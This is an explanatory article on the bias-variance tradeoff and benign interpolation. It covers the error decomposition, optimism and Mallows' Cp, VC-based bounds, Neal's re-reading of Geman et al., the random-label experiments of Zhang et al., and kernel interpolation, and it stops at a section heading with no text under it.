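# Does the bias-variance tradeoff still govern generalisation, and when must a model be kept from fitting its training data perfectly?

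## Prediction error, bias, variance and perfect fit

The bias-variance tradeoff is the claim that making a model more flexible reduces its error due to bias but increases its error due to variance. *Bias* is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across different training sets. *Variance* measures how much its predictions change from one training set to another. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias, while a curve that passes through every point has low bias but changes shape whenever the points change. On the textbook account, prediction error is lowest at medium flexibility, and a model that fits its training data perfectly is too flexible.

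*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) traces the idea back at least to 1952, when the statistician Ulf Grenander called it an "uncertainty principle". Machine learning researchers adopted it mainly from a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues, who wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Since then, neural networks and random forests have often fitted their training data perfectly and still predicted well. Whether that refutes the tradeoff depends a good deal on what one means by bias, complexity and prediction error.

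### The setting

Suppose that a quantity $y$ depends on an input $x$, usually a list of numbers, through an unknown function $f^*$ plus noise:

$$y = f^*(x) + \varepsilon .$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The input might be the activity of a patient's genes, and the *label* $y$ might be the right dose of a drug. A learning method takes a *training sample* of $n$ such pairs, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, and produces a function $\hat f$ that predicts the label for any input. The score is the squared difference between prediction and label.

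The model also assumes the noise is independent of $x$. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, warn that this is a strong assumption, because it rules out data whose labels are noisier in some regions than in others. But it simplifies the algebra, and most theory on the subject adopts it.

### The decomposition, and the tradeoff

Take one input $x_0$ and a fresh label $y_0 = f^*(x_0)+\varepsilon_0$. Now imagine repeating the whole exercise many times, with a new training sample and so a new $\hat f$ each time, and write $\bar f(x_0)$ for the average prediction over all these repetitions. The error splits into three pieces:

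$$y_0-\hat f(x_0) = \varepsilon_0 + \big[f^*(x_0)-\bar f(x_0)\big] + \big[\bar f(x_0)-\hat f(x_0)\big].$$

Square both sides and take the average. The middle piece is a constant. The first and the last both have mean zero, and they are independent of each other, since the fresh noise has nothing to do with the training sample. All the cross terms therefore vanish, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_0-\hat f(x_0))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(f^*(x_0)-\bar f(x_0)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x_0)-\bar f(x_0))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

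This is the *bias-variance decomposition*. The derivation doesn't depend on how $\hat f$ was produced, so it holds for a straight line and for a network with a billion parameters, but it does depend on squared error. Neal notes that the usual classification losses, such as the share of wrong answers, don't split into a sum as cleanly.

The decomposition is an identity, and it does not prove that there is a *tradeoff* between bias and variance. Suppose that the noise variance is 1 and that a simple method has squared bias 4 and variance 1, for an expected error of 6. A more complex method might have squared bias 1 and variance 3, for an error of 5, or squared bias 1 and variance 0.5, for an error of 2.5. The identity holds in every case, but only the method with variance 3 trades higher variance for lower bias. As Neal points out, the identity forces variance up when bias falls only if the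 total error stays the same, which it need not do. *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off* (2020) gives a formal version of the distinction, in which a tradeoff exists when a limit on one of the two terms restricts how small the other can be.

Textbooks usually mean something stronger by the bias-variance tradeoff, a pattern that appears as model complexity increases. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, still draw it in the classic way. Squared bias falls steadily with complexity and variance rises steadily, so the error curve is U-shaped and the best model is at the bottom, where the two slopes cancel. This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds can depend on the family of models and on how complexity is measured, such as by the number of parameters, the depth of a tree or the strength of a penalty.

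"Repeating the whole exercise" can mean redrawing both the training inputs and their labels, or keeping the inputs and redrawing only the labels. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that keeping the inputs fixed tends to give a larger bias and a smaller variance for the same method, because differences between samples of inputs no longer count as variance. Neural networks add another source of variance because their training starts from random settings, and Neal measures that part separately. Two papers can therefore report different biases for the same network without contradicting each other.

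### Perfect fit is not the same as overfitting

The *training error* is the average squared error on the data that the method learned from:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

A method *interpolates*, or fits perfectly, when its training error is zero, so $\hat f(x_i)=y_i$ for every training point. If the labels are noisy, an interpolating method returns $f^*(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$ at each training input. Interpolation by itself constrains $\hat f$ only at the $n$ training points.

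*Overfitting* means fitting the training data so closely that prediction suffers. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman write in a standard textbook that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, objects that the dictionary sense of overfitting already includes the damage to prediction. The popular phrase "benign overfitting" then contradicts itself, so Curth prefers *benign interpolation*, meaning interpolation of noisy data that adds little or no prediction error. The wording matters because defining overfitting as zero training error assumes that a perfect fit harms prediction, which needs evidence.

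Overfitting is harder to quantify. Curth cites a definition by Efron and Tibshirani, who measure it as prediction error minus training error. An interpolating method has zero training error, so this measure equals its whole prediction error, which with noisy labels is at least $\sigma^2$ at a new input even if the predictions there are perfect. A large gap is therefore not enough to show harm. One has to compare the method's prediction error with either the noise floor $\sigma^2$ or the error of the same method when something stops it from interpolating. A model can also stop short of zero training error and still have fitted the noise closely enough to predict badly.

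### Two targets for prediction

So far "prediction error" has meant error at some input $x_0$, and it remains to fix where that input comes from. *In-sample error* keeps the training inputs and draws a fresh label $\tilde y_i$ at each:

$$\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\tilde y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

*Out-of-sample error* draws a new input along with its label, from the same source as the training data:

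$$\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(y_0-\hat f(x_0))^2\big].$$

Rosset and Tibshirani call these the Same-X and the Random-X error. They reserve "Fixed-X" for training inputs that are not random, such as doses an experimenter picks in advance. The decomposition applies to both targets, with bias and variance averaged over the training inputs for Same-X error and over new inputs for Random-X error. In-sample error differs from training error because the labels carry new noise, even though the inputs are the same. The same methods can rank differently on the two targets.

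### The methods, and the weights behind them

Several of the methods at issue share a form that makes them easy to compare. A *smoother* predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\hat f(x_0) = \sum_{i=1}^n s_i(x_0)\,y_i .$$

The weights $s_i(x_0)$ depend on where the prediction falls. If the training inputs are fixed and the weights do not depend on the labels, bias and variance follow at once, as Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, set out:

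$$\text{bias} = f^*(x_0)-\sum_i s_i(x_0) f^*(x_i), \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2\sum_i s_i(x_0)^2 .$$

Spreading the weight over many labels averages out their noise, whereas putting it all on one label keeps that label's noise in full. The sum of squared weights is also used to compute *effective parameters*, a measure of complexity that replaces the plain count of parameters.

***k*-nearest neighbours** finds the $k$ training inputs closest to $x_0$ and averages their labels. Each neighbour has weight $1/k$ and every other point has weight zero, so the variance is $\sigma^2/k$. The method is most complex at $k=1$, where each training input is its own nearest neighbour and the method interpolates, provided no two inputs coincide. At $k=n$ it predicts the average of all the labels everywhere.

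**Least squares** fits a linear function with $p$ coefficients $\beta$, one for each input variable, by making the training error as small as possible. Let $X$ be the table of training inputs, with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. When $p\le n$ and no column is redundant there is a single best fit, with weights

$$s(x_0) = x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

When $p>n$, as with thousands of genes and a few hundred patients, $X^\top X$ has no inverse and infinitely many coefficient vectors fit equally well. The *minimum-norm* solution is the one whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. Its weights are

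$$s(x_0) = x_0^\top X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1},$$

provided no row of $X$ is redundant. Putting the training inputs in place of $x_0$ gives $XX^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}$, the identity matrix. Each training point then gets weight one on its own label and zero on all the others, so the solution interpolates. The change happens at $p=n$, the *interpolation threshold*.

Models that fit the training data exactly can still predict differently on new inputs. Suppose a linear model with two coefficients and no intercept has one training point, $x=(1,2)$ with $y=5$. The coefficient pairs $(5,0)$, $(0,2.5)$ and $(1,2)$ all fit it exactly. Their squared norms are 25, 6.25 and 5, and $(1,2)$ is the minimum-norm solution. At the new input $(1,0)$, the three pairs predict 5, 0 and 1.

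**A decision tree** splits the input space into boxes using yes-or-no questions, each about one variable ("is $x_3$ above 0.4?"). It predicts the average training label in the box, or *leaf*, where $x_0$ falls. If that leaf holds $m$ training points, each has weight $1/m$ and all other training points have weight zero. A tree interpolates if it keeps splitting until every leaf holds a single training point.

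**A random forest** averages the predictions of many trees, so its weights are the averages of the trees' weights. The standard version, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, makes the trees differ by fitting each one to a *bootstrap* sample, drawn at random from the training data with replacement, and by allowing each split to use only a random subset of the variables. Because a bootstrap sample leaves some points out, the forest does not generally interpolate exactly, whereas a forest of fully grown trees without bootstrapping does.

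Trees and forests are smoothers, but a tree uses the training labels to choose its splits, so the weights depend on $y$ (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024, *Why do Random Forests Work?*). The formulas for bias and variance above therefore no longer hold exactly, although the prediction is still a weighted average of training labels.

**A neural network** passes the input through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by adjustable numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training starts these numbers at random values and changes them in small steps that reduce the training error. In general, no formula gives the trained network's prediction as a weighted sum of the labels, so a network is not a smoother in the same direct sense. Large networks can usually interpolate.

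### Restricting fit and preferring some fits to others

The three coefficient pairs above show that perfect fit does not determine a method's prediction at a new input. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make the same point by counting functions in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose that inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and that the data are $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit all three observations, and for each possible value at 0, exactly $19^{15}$ of them take that value. The obvious guess, $f(x)=x$, predicts 0 at that input, while $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, reduced modulo 19, fits the same data and predicts 9.

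A method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it choose one such function over another. It is not directly related to the bias in the decomposition. Every method that predicts better than chance needs an inductive bias, whether or not it interpolates. Inductive bias differs from *restricting fit*, which means any step that keeps a model from interpolating, such as a smaller model, a penalty, early stopping or shallower trees.

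Restricting the class of functions does not remove the need to prefer some functions over others. In the example of Ebtekar and colleagues, the straight lines modulo 19 form a small class of 361 functions that contains $f(x)=x$. But one can build another class of 361 functions that contains the cubic, so a rule to "use a small class" gives no reason to pick the lines.

A penalty can both prevent a perfect fit and favour small coefficients, so people often confuse the two effects. *Ridge regression* minimises the sum of squared training errors plus $\lambda$ times the sum of squared coefficients, and it has both effects when $\lambda$ is above zero. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero when $p>n$, the solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, which fits the training data perfectly but still has the smallest sum of squared coefficients of any perfect fit.

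Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls a preference of this kind a *soft* inductive bias, as opposed to one that rules functions out. Wilson's example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit every point, and the penalty selects the line. If fitting the data takes a more complicated curve, the higher-order terms are still available.

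For ridge regression or Wilson's polynomial, the preference is explicit in the formula. In a neural network, it comes partly from the training procedure, without anyone having to specify it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, is built around four questions, one of which is what preference the algorithm imposes.

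## The case for restricting fit

The classical advice is to keep a model from fitting its training data perfectly, because a model that reproduces noisy labels has also learned their noise. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) supports this advice by comparing two extreme methods. Suppose the observations come from a smooth curve plus noise. A method that draws a curve through every observation has no bias at the training inputs, because each label equals the true value on average, but its variance there is the full noise variance $\sigma^2$. A method that ignores the data and always returns the same curve has no variance, but its bias is large unless that curve happens to be close to the true one. A method between these extremes often predicts better than either.

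Geman and colleagues called the bias-variance tradeoff a dilemma because both ways of resolving it have drawbacks. A method flexible enough to learn almost any function is sensitive to the accidents of its sample, so it needs a very large one. A method that needs little data has to start from assumptions, which are likely to be wrong for hard problems such as vision. They concluded that learning such tasks was essentially impossible without carefully designed preferences in the machine's architecture, which is a claim about inductive bias as much as about fit.

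Textbooks made this a general rule. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman equate zero training error with overfitting and say that such a model "will typically generalize poorly", a line Curth quotes as the standard view. Neal, Mittal, Baratin and colleagues (2018) collected similar statements from other textbooks in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. The word "typically" makes the warning an empirical claim, so whether it holds depends on measurements.

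### Where bias and variance do trade off

Geman and colleagues measured bias and variance directly. In their first task, a sine curve divided the points in a rectangle into two classes. They trained each method on 100 different samples of 100 points, then estimated bias from the average prediction and variance from the spread around it. In a noisy version, they shifted each point at random before deciding its class.

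For *k*-nearest neighbours, bias rose and variance fell as $k$ increased. The best $k$ was two or three without noise and eight or nine with it, so averaging over more neighbours helped when the labels were noisy. Neural networks with one layer of hidden units between input and output showed a similar pattern. The network with 15 hidden units predicted best without noise, but a network with a single hidden unit predicted better than it did when noise was added.

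The second task used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people. Geman and colleagues made it harder by flipping each pixel with probability 0.2. They trained on 200 images at a time and tested on 600 others. Test error again followed a clear U-shaped curve for nearest neighbours, and also for kernel regression, which averages all the training labels with weights that shrink with distance.

Neal lists other cases in which the tradeoff has good support, including cubic splines with varying smoothing, decision trees of varying size, and polynomials of varying degree. In boosting, which adds up many weak predictors one after another, test error often keeps falling for many rounds, but Bühlmann and Yu showed in 2003 that variance still grows, at an ever slower rate. A falling error curve therefore cannot show whether a tradeoff exists, and one has to measure bias and variance separately.

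### Why training error flatters a model

The classical case also has a theoretical side. Training error is too low a guide to prediction error, and a short calculation shows by how much. Hold the training inputs fixed. At input $x_i$, compare the label $y_i$ that the method has seen with a fresh label $\tilde y_i$ from the same distribution. The mean squared difference between two random quantities equals the variance of their difference plus the squared difference of their means, so

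$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i-\hat f(x_i))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y_i)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x_i)) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat f(x_i)) + \big(\mathbb{E}y_i-\mathbb{E}\hat f(x_i)\big)^2,$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde y_i-\hat f(x_i))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\tilde y_i)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x_i)) + \big(\mathbb{E}\tilde y_i-\mathbb{E}\hat f(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

The second line has no covariance term because the method never saw $\tilde y_i$. The two labels have the same mean and variance, so all the other terms agree. Subtracting the first line from the second and averaging over the $n$ inputs gives

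$$\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{in}} - \mathbb{E}[\text{training error}] = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}\big(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\big).$$

Statisticians call this difference the *optimism* of the training error. It grows with the influence that each label has on the prediction at its own input. The derivation holds for any method, including trees and neural networks. Course notes from the University of Toronto give the same formula for the error rate in classification.

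For a smoother whose weights do not depend on the labels, the covariance is $\sigma^2 s_i(x_i)$, the noise variance times the weight that label $i$ receives in its own prediction. The optimism is then $2\sigma^2/n$ times the sum of those weights, which is called the *degrees of freedom*. In the examples in *Modeling Basics* (Tibshirani and Wasserman, 2015), predicting the average label everywhere uses 1 degree of freedom, *k*-nearest neighbours uses $n/k$, least squares with $p\le n$ coefficients uses $p$, and a perfect fit uses all $n$.

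Optimism is a gap and not an error. A more complex model has a larger gap, but it still predicts better if it lowers the training error by more than the gap grows. *Mallows' $C_p$*, a rule for choosing among linear models, does this sum. For a model with $d$ coefficients it is

$$C_p = \text{training error} + \frac{2\hat\sigma^2 d}{n},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is an estimate of the noise variance, usually from the largest model under consideration. The rule is to pick the model with the lowest value. Take $n=100$ and three linear models, each containing all the variables of the one before:

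| Coefficients | Training error | Penalty | $C_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.06 | 1.36 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The noise estimate comes from the third model, which has 20 coefficients. Its squared errors add up to $100\times 0.80=80$, and dividing by $100-20$ gives $\hat\sigma^2=1$. This model has the lowest training error. But compared with the six-coefficient model, its 14 extra coefficients lower the training error by only 0.15 and raise the penalty by 0.28, so the six-coefficient model has the lowest $C_p$.

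Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture 21* concludes from the formula that minimising training error is "guaranteed to pick models which are too large". That is fair for nested linear models with fewer coefficients than observations, where the largest model always has the lowest training error whether or not its extra variables matter. The conclusion doesn't carry over to models that interpolate. With 100 coefficients and 100 observations, the noise estimate in the example becomes zero divided by zero. Even with a known $\sigma^2$, every perfect fit has the same $n$ degrees of freedom and the same training error, so $C_p$ gives them all the same score. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (Luan, Lee and Zhu, 2021) attributes this to the classical measure of degrees of freedom being based on in-sample error.

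$C_p$ has two smaller limitations even for ordinary models. Tibshirani and Wasserman note that the score is unbiased for a model fixed in advance but too low, on average, for a model chosen by comparing scores. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that $C_p$ estimates the average error of models fitted to many possible training sets, rather than the error of the particular model being assessed.

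Cross-validation avoids the restriction to fixed inputs. It holds out each part of the data in turn, fits the model to the rest, and measures the error on the held-out part. When a linear model has few coefficients relative to $n$, leaving out one point at a time gives nearly the same answer as $C_p$. But cross-validation adds no penalty for complexity, so it will select a model that fits its training data perfectly if that model predicts the held-out points best.

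### What low capacity guarantees

Statistical learning theory gives an argument for simple models that applies to new inputs as well as those in the training sample. It mostly treats classification, where a *classifier* $h$ assigns each input one of two labels. $L_S(h)$ is the share of the training sample that $h$ gets wrong, and $L_D(h)$ is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The theory assumes that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution.

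If a classifier is chosen before seeing the data, its training error is an average of $n$ independent outcomes, right or wrong, so it approaches the true error as $n$ grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two differ by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. But a learning method chooses its classifier after seeing the data, and from many candidates it tends to choose one whose training error is low partly by luck. The covariance term measures the same problem in regression.

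The remedy is to require that training error and true error be close for every classifier in the class $H$ at once. If $H$ contains $|H|$ classifiers, the chance that at least one of them breaks the limit is at most $|H|$ times the chance for one. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|L_S(h)-L_D(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in } H .$$

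*Uniform convergence* bounds the gap between training error and true error for every classifier in a class at once. With 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is 0.073 for a class of a thousand classifiers and 0.094 for a class of a million. But a class that can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way needs $2^{1000}$ classifiers, which raises the margin to 0.59. A perfect training score would then guarantee only that the true error is below 59%, which is weaker than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

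Most useful classes are infinite, so the theory replaces $|H|$ with a measure of *capacity*, usually the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A class has uniform convergence if and only if its capacity is finite, and the margin shrinks as capacity falls (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*). Capacity differs from the number of parameters. For example, classifiers built from the curves $\sin\alpha x$ have one parameter, $\alpha$, but infinite VC dimension, because a wave of high enough frequency can fit any labels on suitably placed points. For neural networks, though, the VC dimension grows with the number of weights.

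Uniform convergence also justifies picking the classifier with the lowest training error, $\hat h$. Let $h^*$ be the best classifier in the class and $\epsilon$ the margin. Then

$$L_D(\hat h)\le L_S(\hat h)+\epsilon\le L_S(h^*)+\epsilon\le L_D(h^*)+2\epsilon .$$

The middle step holds because $\hat h$ has the lowest training error, and the first and last steps hold because the margin applies to both classifiers. The true error of $\hat h$ is therefore at most $2\epsilon$ above the lowest true error in the class. If the class is too small, even its best classifier may have a high error, which conflicts with the aim of keeping capacity low.

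*Structural risk minimisation*, due to Vladimir Vapnik, turns the conflict into a rule. It arranges classes $H_1, H_2,\dots,H_k$ in order of capacity, divides $\delta$ among them so that all the margins hold together, and picks the classifier that minimises

$$L_S(h)+\epsilon_{i(h)}(n,\delta/k),$$

where $i(h)$ is the first class that contains $h$. The second term is the price of capacity. Suppose there are three classes, with a hundred, a million and $10^{20}$ classifiers, and again $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. The margins are 0.069, 0.096 and 0.159. If the best training errors are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06, the totals are 0.269, 0.196 and 0.219, and the rule picks from the middle class. It gives up some fit in return for a better guarantee.

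The rule allows a perfect fit. If some classifier in the largest class had zero training error, its total would be 0.159 and the rule would select it. The theory is an argument against using a class so rich that it could have fitted any labels.

### What the theorems leave open

A guarantee that holds for every data distribution is possible if and only if the model class has finite capacity. When capacity is infinite, the guarantee fails on some distributions, but the one that produced the data need not be among them. Sterkenburg and colleagues state explicitly that such a class may predict well on the distributions that suit it, even though nobody can guarantee this in advance.

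An upper bound on error that grows with capacity does not show that the error itself grows. Neal points out that proving that added capacity does harm would require a lower bound that applies to the problems people actually face, not just to the worst case.

In their textbook, Abu-Mostafa and colleagues defend a more modest use of the bounds. They concede that the VC bound is loose but say that "it tends to be equally loose for different learning models", so it can still rank them. This defence looks weak for neural networks. In a blog post about the thesis, Neal cites 2017 work by Neyshabur and colleagues in which many such bounds were negatively correlated with the quantity they bound, so ranking models by these bounds would often reverse their true order.

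When labels are noisy, a model that fits its training data perfectly has a gap between training and test error at least as large as the error rate of the best possible classifier. This holds however much data there is, so no theorem can show that the gap vanishes, as Sterkenburg and colleagues observe. Much of deep learning is in this position, since large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels.

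### Neal's re-reading of the network measurements

Those theorems don't settle the dispute over neural networks, so it is left to experiment, and the founding experiments are less clear than their reputation suggests. Geman and colleagues reported that in networks "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units". On the digits, they trained networks with up to 24 hidden units, mostly using 50 different training sets per size. The largest had about 6,400 weights, fitted to 200 images.

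Their plot shows variance falling for the largest networks, a "dip in variance" they attributed to convergence problems and perhaps to stopping training early. Neal objects that the dip covers roughly the last two-thirds of the plot. In the noise-free version of the sine-curve task, variance was already falling between about 7 and 15 hidden units. On this reading, the paper never had strong evidence of a tradeoff in network width. Neal compares this to Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which was too low and which later physicists corrected only slowly. The curve people expected had likewise influenced how they read the data.

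The objection seems right about width, but the digit plot is weak evidence for either side. For each network size, Geman and colleagues chose the number of training steps that gave the lowest total error. The plot therefore compares only networks with restricted fit, and it cannot show what happens when a large network trains until it fits its data perfectly.

The same experiments also showed a tradeoff in training time, and this result holds up better. With four hidden units, prediction error was lowest after about 100 training steps, although training error went on falling. After that, bias kept shrinking while variance kept growing. This supports early stopping for small networks on noisy images, whatever one concludes about width.

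Neal and coauthors also trained 50 networks with one hidden layer at each width, each on a different resampling of the training data, and generally continued long after the networks fit every training label. On several image sets and a small regression task, both bias and variance fell as the networks became very wide. Neal concludes that textbooks should keep the tradeoff but present it as true of some methods under some measures of complexity. Increasing depth, for example, may affect bias and variance differently from increasing width.

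### Who still gives the advice, and for which problems

A 2026 course on machine learning theory at CWI, the Dutch national research centre for mathematics and computer science, still teaches the bias-variance tradeoff, alongside double descent. Neal also does not dispute the classical advice for nearest neighbours and kernel regression, where one can see variance rise as the averaging gets narrower.

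Sterkenburg and colleagues defend the theory as a source of guarantees about prediction. To have such a guarantee before seeing new data, one must still keep the model class simple or trade fit for simplicity. They add that perfect fit still leads to poor prediction in many applications. When a model that fits perfectly does predict well, the usual explanation is that the algorithm tends to select simple functions from those that fit. They are wary of such explanations. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class, and they know of no comparable theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to good prediction.

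Curth makes a narrower, more practical argument that restricting fit still matters when the training inputs are likely to recur with new labels. This happens in designed experiments, where someone fixes the inputs in advance, and when records leave out relevant detail. If a database stores only whether a patient is over 65, many different patients share one recorded input, and a model that copies one patient's noisy outcome will predict the next patient's outcome badly.

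A third case is causal inference. To estimate a drug's effect, an analyst may first use machine learning to predict each patient's outcome and chance of receiving treatment, then use those predictions to calculate the effect. If the analyst makes predictions for the same patients used to train the models, an outcome model that fits perfectly returns each patient's own outcome, including the noise. The usual protection is to train the models on one part of the sample and make predictions for another, and Curth advises analysts to keep doing so.

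## The case that perfect fit can be harmless

Most of the classical evidence comes from models that are too small to fit their training data exactly, or from large ones whose training stopped early. Since about 2018, some researchers have argued that the U-shaped curve is right for such models but not for all models. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, divides machine learning into two regimes. In the "classical" regime, a model cannot fit arbitrary labels, there is typically one best fit, and training error is a fair guide to test error. In the "modern" regime, a model has enough parameters to fit any labels, and many parameter settings do so. How well it predicts then depends on which of those settings training produces.

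The claim is that a model that fits its training data perfectly, even when the labels are noisy, often predicts about as well as the best alternative. Belkin does not think that good prediction requires a perfect fit, and notes that in certain models adding a penalty provably gives better predictions.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) started much of the argument with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard image classifiers again with the same settings. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes.

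They also trained the networks on the real labels with and without *explicit regularisers*, which are methods practitioners add to constrain a model. These were weight decay (a penalty on squared weights, as in ridge regression), data augmentation (extra training images made by cropping or altering the originals) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

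| Network and data | Test, real labels, regularisers on | Test, real labels, regularisers off | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 77.8 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 0.1 |

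The networks memorised nearly all of the training set even when the labels were random, though test accuracy was at chance because there was nothing to learn. On CIFAR-10, fitting random labels took longer than fitting the real ones by only a small constant factor. The networks even fitted images whose pixels were pure noise. Size alone makes this possible, since Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, and every network they trained on those images had more than a million.

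The result rules out one defence of the classical theory, that a network's nominal size is irrelevant because the training algorithm only ever reaches a small, simple subset of the functions the network could represent. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, if that subset were simple, training error would have to be close to true error. Training error on random labels, where true error is high, would then also have been high, but it was near zero.

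Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap between training and test error. The CIFAR-10 results support this, since removing every regulariser lowered test accuracy by at most about five points. Test accuracy varied much more between architectures. Without regularisers, all four networks fitted their CIFAR-10 training data perfectly, yet their test accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 85.8%, which suggests that inductive bias explains the differences.

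The ImageNet row gives less support to the claim that perfect fit is harmless. Turning off the regularisers raised training accuracy from 92.2% to 99.5% and lowered test accuracy by 18 points. Data augmentation alone recovered 13 of those points, but it does more than restrict fit, because it also adds information about which changes to an image leave its class unchanged. Still, the network with the highest test accuracy did not have the highest training accuracy.

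The runs with partly random labels are similarly limited as evidence. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily towards the 90% of random guessing. The networks still learned from the signal that remained. But a network with fewer correct labels would do worse anyway, and these runs include no matching network that was kept from fitting the wrong ones, so they don't show how much of the extra error came from fitting them.

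### Why a bound on the gap cannot explain it

A short calculation from Belkin shows how little room noisy labels leave for the classical bounds on the gap between training and true error.

Take a problem with two classes in which the input settles the correct label. Now replace a share $q$ of all labels, in training and test data alike, with the result of a coin flip. Half of the replaced labels will be right by luck, so even the best possible classifier is wrong on a share $q/2$ of new examples. An interpolating classifier $\hat h$ has training error $L_S(\hat h)=0$, so its gap is its whole true error:

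$$L_D(\hat h)-L_S(\hat h)=L_D(\hat h)\ \ge\ \frac{q}{2}.$$

A correct bound on the gap must therefore be at least $q/2$, however many examples there are. To be useful, it must also be below $1/2$, the error of random guessing. With $q=0.8$, it has to fall between 0.40 and 0.50. Typical bounds contain logarithmic factors and loose constants that make them far too imprecise for this. They also rest on a measure of capacity that does not depend on the noise level, so they seem unlikely to fall in the right interval except by accident.

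The calculation matters only if perfect fits to noisy labels do predict well. Belkin concedes that the random-label experiment does not settle this, because the real image labels are fairly clean. If there is almost no noise, some bounds that depend on the particular training sample can still say something about a perfect fit. The noisy case needed its own experiments, and these came from *kernel machines*, which predict with

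$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i K(x_i,x),$$

where $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. Solving $n$ linear equations for the $\alpha_i$ gives the one function of this form that passes through every label. It is a smoother, since the $\alpha_i$ are weighted sums of the labels.

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, fitted such machines to six real and two synthetic data sets, with varying amounts of added label noise. The interpolating machines predicted nearly as well as the best possible classifier. With the Laplacian kernel, $K(x,z)=e^{-\|x-z\|/s}$ with width $s$, this held even when 80% of the labels were corrupted. Stopping training early helped only slightly. They also proved that, with noisy labels and a smooth kernel, the norm of any function that fits the data grows almost exponentially with the number of examples.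 Most existing error bounds for kernels depend on that norm, so they get worse with more data, while the measured error does not.

Zhang and colleagues had similarly found that a kernel machine that fitted all the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, had a test error of 1.2%, and that adding a penalty did not improve it. On CIFAR-10, with better input features, a penalty reduced the error slightly, from 17% to 15%.

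These results concern classification error, which counts only whether the predicted class is right. If the classes are coded as $-1$ and $1$, a prediction of 0.2 when the ideal is 0.9 still gets the class right, although its squared error is large. A good deal of label noise can therefore affect a method's predictions without changing its decisions, so good classification under noise does not imply low squared error.

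### Interpolating methods with a guarantee

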